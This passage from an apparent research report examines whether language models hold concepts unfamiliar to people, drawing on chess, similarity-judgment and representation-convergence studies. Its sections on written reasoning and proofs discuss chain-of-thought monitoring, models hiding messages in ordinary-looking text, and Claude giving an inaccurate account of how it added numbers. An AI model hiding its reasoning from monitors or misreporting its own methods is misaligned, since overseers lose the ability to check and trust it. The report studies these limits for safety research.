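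The researchers tested the ideas on positions the models hadn't seen, including near misses, where the game follows the good line for a while and then goes wrong. Near misses expose shallow explanations such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which may separate the good positions from the bad ones but is still true after the mistake. An idea's score was the lowest of its accuracies on good positions, bad positions and near misses. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1% when the researchers simply asked it for explanations, and 29.6% when it first built up a stock of ideas by testing them on 200,000 positions.

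Some of the ideas would not appear in any chess book. One counts only the pieces in a block of squares in the middle of the board. Another compares the share of each side's legal moves that would risk losing the moved piece. A sentence is enough to explain each of them, as expected from a method that accepts only ideas a model can write as a program. Press and Golubev don't claim that Stockfish uses these ideas.

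Fifteen titled players preferred these explanations to the ones from simple prompting 59.9% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.5% to 70.9%. The interval includes 50%, so the players may have had no real preference. Even a clear preference wouldn't have shown that they learned anything, because nobody tested their chess afterwards.

Two other studies from 2026 contain parts of a better test. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, researchers randomly assigned novice tutors to different written guidelines and compared how well they then responded to students' mistakes. A language model had written some of the guidelines, but the knowledge in them came from human experts. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, people got three wordless hints and then had to point to the part of a picture where a vision model's feature was strongest. The same task would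 work for a language model's feature, with passages of text in place of pictures. A second group could get hints for a different feature, for comparison.

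## How common unfamiliar concepts and methods are likely to be

Nobody has surveyed the concepts in a language model to find how many are unfamiliar to people, so any estimate has to rest on indirect evidence. The existing percentages measure other things. Roughly 15% of dictionary features line up with the J-space, which means the model is disposed to put them into words, but the rest may still be familiar to people. The share of AlphaZero's concepts that passed Schut's filters depends on how strict the filters were.

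The first piece of evidence is that language models learn from human writing. Representing the causes of a text helps a model predict what comes next, and the writer's concepts are among the main causes. For example, a model that can tell irony from sincerity will better predict how a film review ends. But text also has patterns that its writers never notice, and training rewards a model for tracking those too. As a result, Claude represents the number of characters in a line as a position along a curve.

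We should therefore expect a model to have most of the concepts that people write about, plus an unknown number of others. The others could outnumber the familiar ones, just as a library could own every book in English and still consist mostly of books in other languages.

### Everyday objects

Psychologists can map people's concepts by showing them three things, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, and asking which is the odd one out. After enough answers, an algorithm can position them so that things people consider similar are close together.

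Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave a version of this test to 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more like a third, drawing on a set of 128 objects, and built a 30-dimensional map from its answers. Then they rotated, resized and shifted each map to fit one based on 4.7 million human judgments, and measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained.

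Models trained to follow instructions matched people significantly better than other models did, while the number of parameters made little difference. Instruction training may have helped partly by teaching models to answer questions, since a model that hasn't learned to do this can do badly on a questionnaire even if its concepts match people's.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, had models make 4.7 million such judgments about 1,854 objects. The resulting map had 66 interpretable dimensions and resembled activity in several human brain regions. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* likewise reports that models based on language models best accounted for people's similarity judgments.

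This is good evidence that models have concepts much like ours for objects such as lions and banjos, but we can't infer much from it about their other concepts. People chose the objects, all of which have names, and the model only needs the concepts it uses to compare them. It could have many unfamiliar concepts and not use any of them in this test.

The match is also uneven. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Some scales covered properties such as how exciting a word is, while others covered the senses or the parts of the body involved. For each model and scale, the team checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

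| Kind of scale | Comparisons | No sign that the model agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, imagery and similar | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and movement. Models also trained on images matched people better on scales related to vision. The gaps between models and people here aren't evidence of unfamiliar concepts, because the models are missing part of a human concept, such as what it's like to use your torso, and nothing here suggests that they have a machine concept in its place.

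### Categories and compression

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, argue for a deeper difference. They collected embeddings from more than 40 models for 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the items into as many groups as people use. The groups scored about 0.45 with the models' input embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories.

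Within categories, the agreement was much weaker. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the team checked whether the vector for "robin" was closer to the one for "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's ratings of typicality was below 0.2. This test is rather crude, because a model could represent typicality along one direction that hardly affects the overall distance between two words' vectors.

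Their main claim is that models compress their concepts more than people do. They score a set of groups by adding two costs:

$$\Big(\log_2 |X| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c} |C_c| \log_2 |C_c|\Big) + \beta \cdot \text{spread}$$

$|X|$ is the number of items, $|C_c|$ is the size of group $c$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is how many bits an item's group reveals about which item it is. For eight animals, it is one bit with two groups of four and two bits with four pairs. The second term is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. The models' groups had a lower total than the human categories at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep "inefficient" concepts that are more flexible.

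But the spread depends on distances between embeddings, and k-means chooses its groups to make those distances small. Human categories weren't chosen that way, so they would probably be more spread out than the k-means groups even if the model used only human categories. The broad agreement on categories is the more reliable result.

### Do models converge on the same concepts?

Other evidence comes from comparing models with one another. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network is trained on images and another on text. If there is one best way to divide the world into concepts, and people have found much of it, then better models should have more of our concepts.

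*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the evidence for that hypothesis came from how researchers measured similarity. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among a set of inputs in two models. When the number of inputs is limited, wide models get a fairly high score even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to get a high score by chance.

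To correct for this, the team shuffled which picture went with which caption, recomputed the score many times, and took a value $\tau$ that shuffled data rarely exceeds. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

where $s$ is the original score and $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible one. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52. The large model looks more similar, but both calibrated scores are 0.17.

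They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the team found no systematic increase in calibrated CKA with model size. They also tested a local measure. For each picture, it takes the ten nearest pictures in the vision model's representation and the ten nearest captions in the language model's, and counts how many match. Chance overlap is about 1%, whatever the models' width, and this measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. The team concludes that models are becoming more similar in which things they represent as close together, but not in how far apart they represent things.

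In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration can remove a real trend. The chance level for the best match over all layers depends on how many dimensions the activations effectively use, so the correction can lower some models' scores more than others'. For the first generation of Llama models, it turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a strongly negative one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers, either middle or final, the trend kept its sign. Whether models converge globally is therefore an open question again, but both teams find that models agree to some extent about which inputs are neighbours.

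### Why convergence doesn't make a concept human

Even complete convergence would only show that models share concepts with each other, not with people. For example, separately trained models use the number circles to add, and people don't add that way.

Models can also be similar for reasons unrelated to reality. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families and found that untrained copies, with random weights, were more alike (average CKA 0.864) than the trained models (0.612). Some of the similarity between untrained models is probably the inflation that Gröger's team described, but it still means that a high score alone is no sign that two models have learned the same thing.

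Similarity scores also don't show how a model computes its answers. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, found that Gemma 4 12B represents the answers to written sums and to pictures of sums in the same arrangement but along different directions, a difference that the similarity score CKA can't detect. They also found that the directions most like Fourier waves had 23% of the full effect on Gemma's answers, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. The best-understood unfamiliar method may therefore explain less in a newer model, and nobody has described what the remaining directions do.

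Two networks can compute the same function with different representations. Suppose a hidden layer holds two numbers, $(a, b)$, and the output is $a + b$. Another network could hold $(10a, b)$ and divide the first number by ten at the end. Both give the same output for every input, but in the second network, inputs that differ in $a$ are much further apart, and many inputs have different neighbours. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse mathematically how function and representation can vary separately in linear networks. A network's function can also change entirely in its later layers while the representation before them stays the same.

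Usama and Chang gave 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 models, and to two larger ones as a check. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be right. The average similarity between the models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models represent questions in similar ways but reason about them differently.

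The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The scores aren't calibrated, which matters when comparing models thousands of dimensions wide on 800 problems. Elsewhere, the paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. And a low score, like a high one, doesn't show whether two models reason alike.

On three of the four kinds of problem, models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong. In maths, they were more alike on easy problems (a CKA of 0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest, after the fact, that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to use similar ones. Even if that's right, we still don't know whether people use the shared method.

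### Chess concepts that fade

The clearest report of a network moving away from human concepts is Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues' *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead, and trained probes for six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but by layer 15 of 18 most were between 50% and 65% accurate.

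The team describes the later layers as drifting towards "alien representations", but the network may simply have dropped information that it no longer needs, since by layer 15 it has nearly finished evaluating a move. To show that something unfamiliar had replaced the human concepts, the team would have to find it and show that it affects the network's moves.

They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. The accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%, even though an outpost is the same thing in both games. So the network's version of the concept, or at least the probe's, depends on the positions that usually occur in chess. Hewitt's team had this kind of mismatch in mind with "sentiment$_M$", a concept close to ours but not the same.

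### What should change the share

Size alone doesn't seem to matter much, at least for concepts people have. Studdiford and colleagues found that parameter count had little effect, and in Shani's test of categories, a 2018 BERT model with 340 million parameters scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. But a bigger model has room for more features of every kind, and tests built from human concepts would miss any unfamiliar ones.

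Reinforcement learning is a better reason to expect unfamiliar methods. The model tries different approaches, and the algorithm reinforces those that earn a reward. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, it doesn't favour the methods people use over better ones they don't use.

In *AI Finds A Way*, David Silver of DeepMind recalls how AlphaGo Zero developed over 40 days of learning Go entirely by playing itself. It first discovered the joseki that people play, which are standard corner sequences that players have refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study too. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had already surprised people by playing a shoulder hit (a move placed diagonally next to an enemy stone) on the fifth line. Players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line.

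This story is encouraging for people who hope to understand such systems. The program learned without human examples, yet it found human ideas before developing its own, which suggests that some of our concepts are good solutions rather than habits. People could also learn the new ideas, as they did with several of AlphaZero's chess ideas. But Go programs can play without explaining their moves, and anyone can copy a joseki, which is a sequence of moves, without understanding why it works.

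Language models start from human text before reinforcement learning begins, so their first successes will mostly come from human methods. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) gives two more reasons for models to stay close to human methods. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from how it wrote before this stage, and its final answers still have to make sense to people. Schulz expects methods beyond human understanding to appear only at very high levels of capability, when human ways of thinking start to hold a model back. That may be right for reasoning that a model writes out, but it is clearly too late an estimate for what happens inside the network, where Llama already added numbers by representing them as points on circles.

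How many unfamiliar concepts a model uses also depends on the kind of data it is trained on. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) found that image networks compare objects mainly by visual properties, whereas people compare them mainly by meaning. Text, unlike pixels, already contains human concepts. Yet Xu's results show that adding pictures to text can make a model more like people, because people also see. We expect the largest share of unfamiliar concepts in models trained on things that people neither perceive nor talk about.

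Finally, a model might reason without words. Current reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. A transformer can do only a limited number of steps in a row for each token, so for longer calculations it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Schulz describes two experimental designs that loosen this limit. One feeds the network's final activations back into its first layer, and the other runs the middle layers several times. Both were small demonstrations as of October 2025. If such designs became standard, models could do long calculations without putting intermediate results into anything like language, which would remove one of the strongest pressures towards human concepts.

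### What the written reasoning shows

While models still reason in text, we can check whether people can follow their reasoning. Schulz distinguishes three reasons they might not. The model may drift into a dialect, hide a message in ordinary-looking text, or use what Schulz calls alien reasoning, which relies on concepts and rules of thumb foreign to human thinking. A person reading alien reasoning might know every word and still need a great deal of extra knowledge to understand it, like a layperson reading a proof in a very abstract branch of mathematics.

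Only the last of these involves unfamiliar concepts, because a dialect or a code can express ordinary thoughts. The comparison with mathematics suggests that people might be able to learn alien reasoning, since mathematicians were once laypeople.

The known cases look like dialect. According to Schulz, evaluations of OpenAI's o3 found that it used unusual terms in non-standard ways that were sometimes hard to interpret. As of late 2025, no model had shown much encoded reasoning unless someone had told or trained it to.

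Legibility is hard to measure. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers don't agree on what the word means. Some call a text legible if a weaker checker can use it to reject bad answers. Others call it legible if a person can follow it, but they often use an AI judge in place of the person. A strong judge might follow a step that no person could, and would then rate alien reasoning as legible. The paper also points out that every sentence of a transcript can make sense while the text skips a crucial step that only a strong model can fill in. A reader could miss an unfamiliar concept if the model used it only in the skipped step.

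A better test would check whether the model needs the text to get the right answer, as well as whether people can understand it. When experts can't follow a passage and the model gets the answer wrong without it, someone could rewrite the passage in plain words. If the model still succeeds with the rewritten version, the original was probably shorthand. If the model fails, and experts still can't follow the original after learning the model's vocabulary, the passage would be a serious candidate for alien reasoning.

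Most of the methods in this report would not appear in a model's written reasoning, even if that reasoning were perfectly legible. Llama represents numbers on circles to add them, and Claude represents line lengths on curves to compare them. Both do this in the computation between one token and the next. Models could therefore use such methods constantly and still write reasoning that looks ordinary.

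### What a proof leaves out

The same is true of mathematical proofs that AI systems find. Experts can judge whether such a proof contains a new idea or combines known methods in a new way. If it defines a new object that makes a hard problem easy, people can learn the definition and use it. But the experts are judging only the proof, which contains what a reader needs to check the result and may not show how the system found it.

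The equation 83 × 97 = 8,051 is a complete proof that 8,051 isn't prime. Someone might have found it by trying one prime after another, or by noticing that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). A network might have found 83 by a method that nobody has ever thought of. The proof would be the same in each case, and a referee would call it elementary.

Rewarding a model whenever its proof passes a checker trains it to write proofs that pass, but doesn't require them to reflect how it chose the decisive step. Similarly, when Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described a valid method that wasn't the one it had used.

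A strange proof is also poor evidence of an unfamiliar concept. A computer can check millions of cases one by one and produce a proof too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, even though a schoolchild could follow every step.
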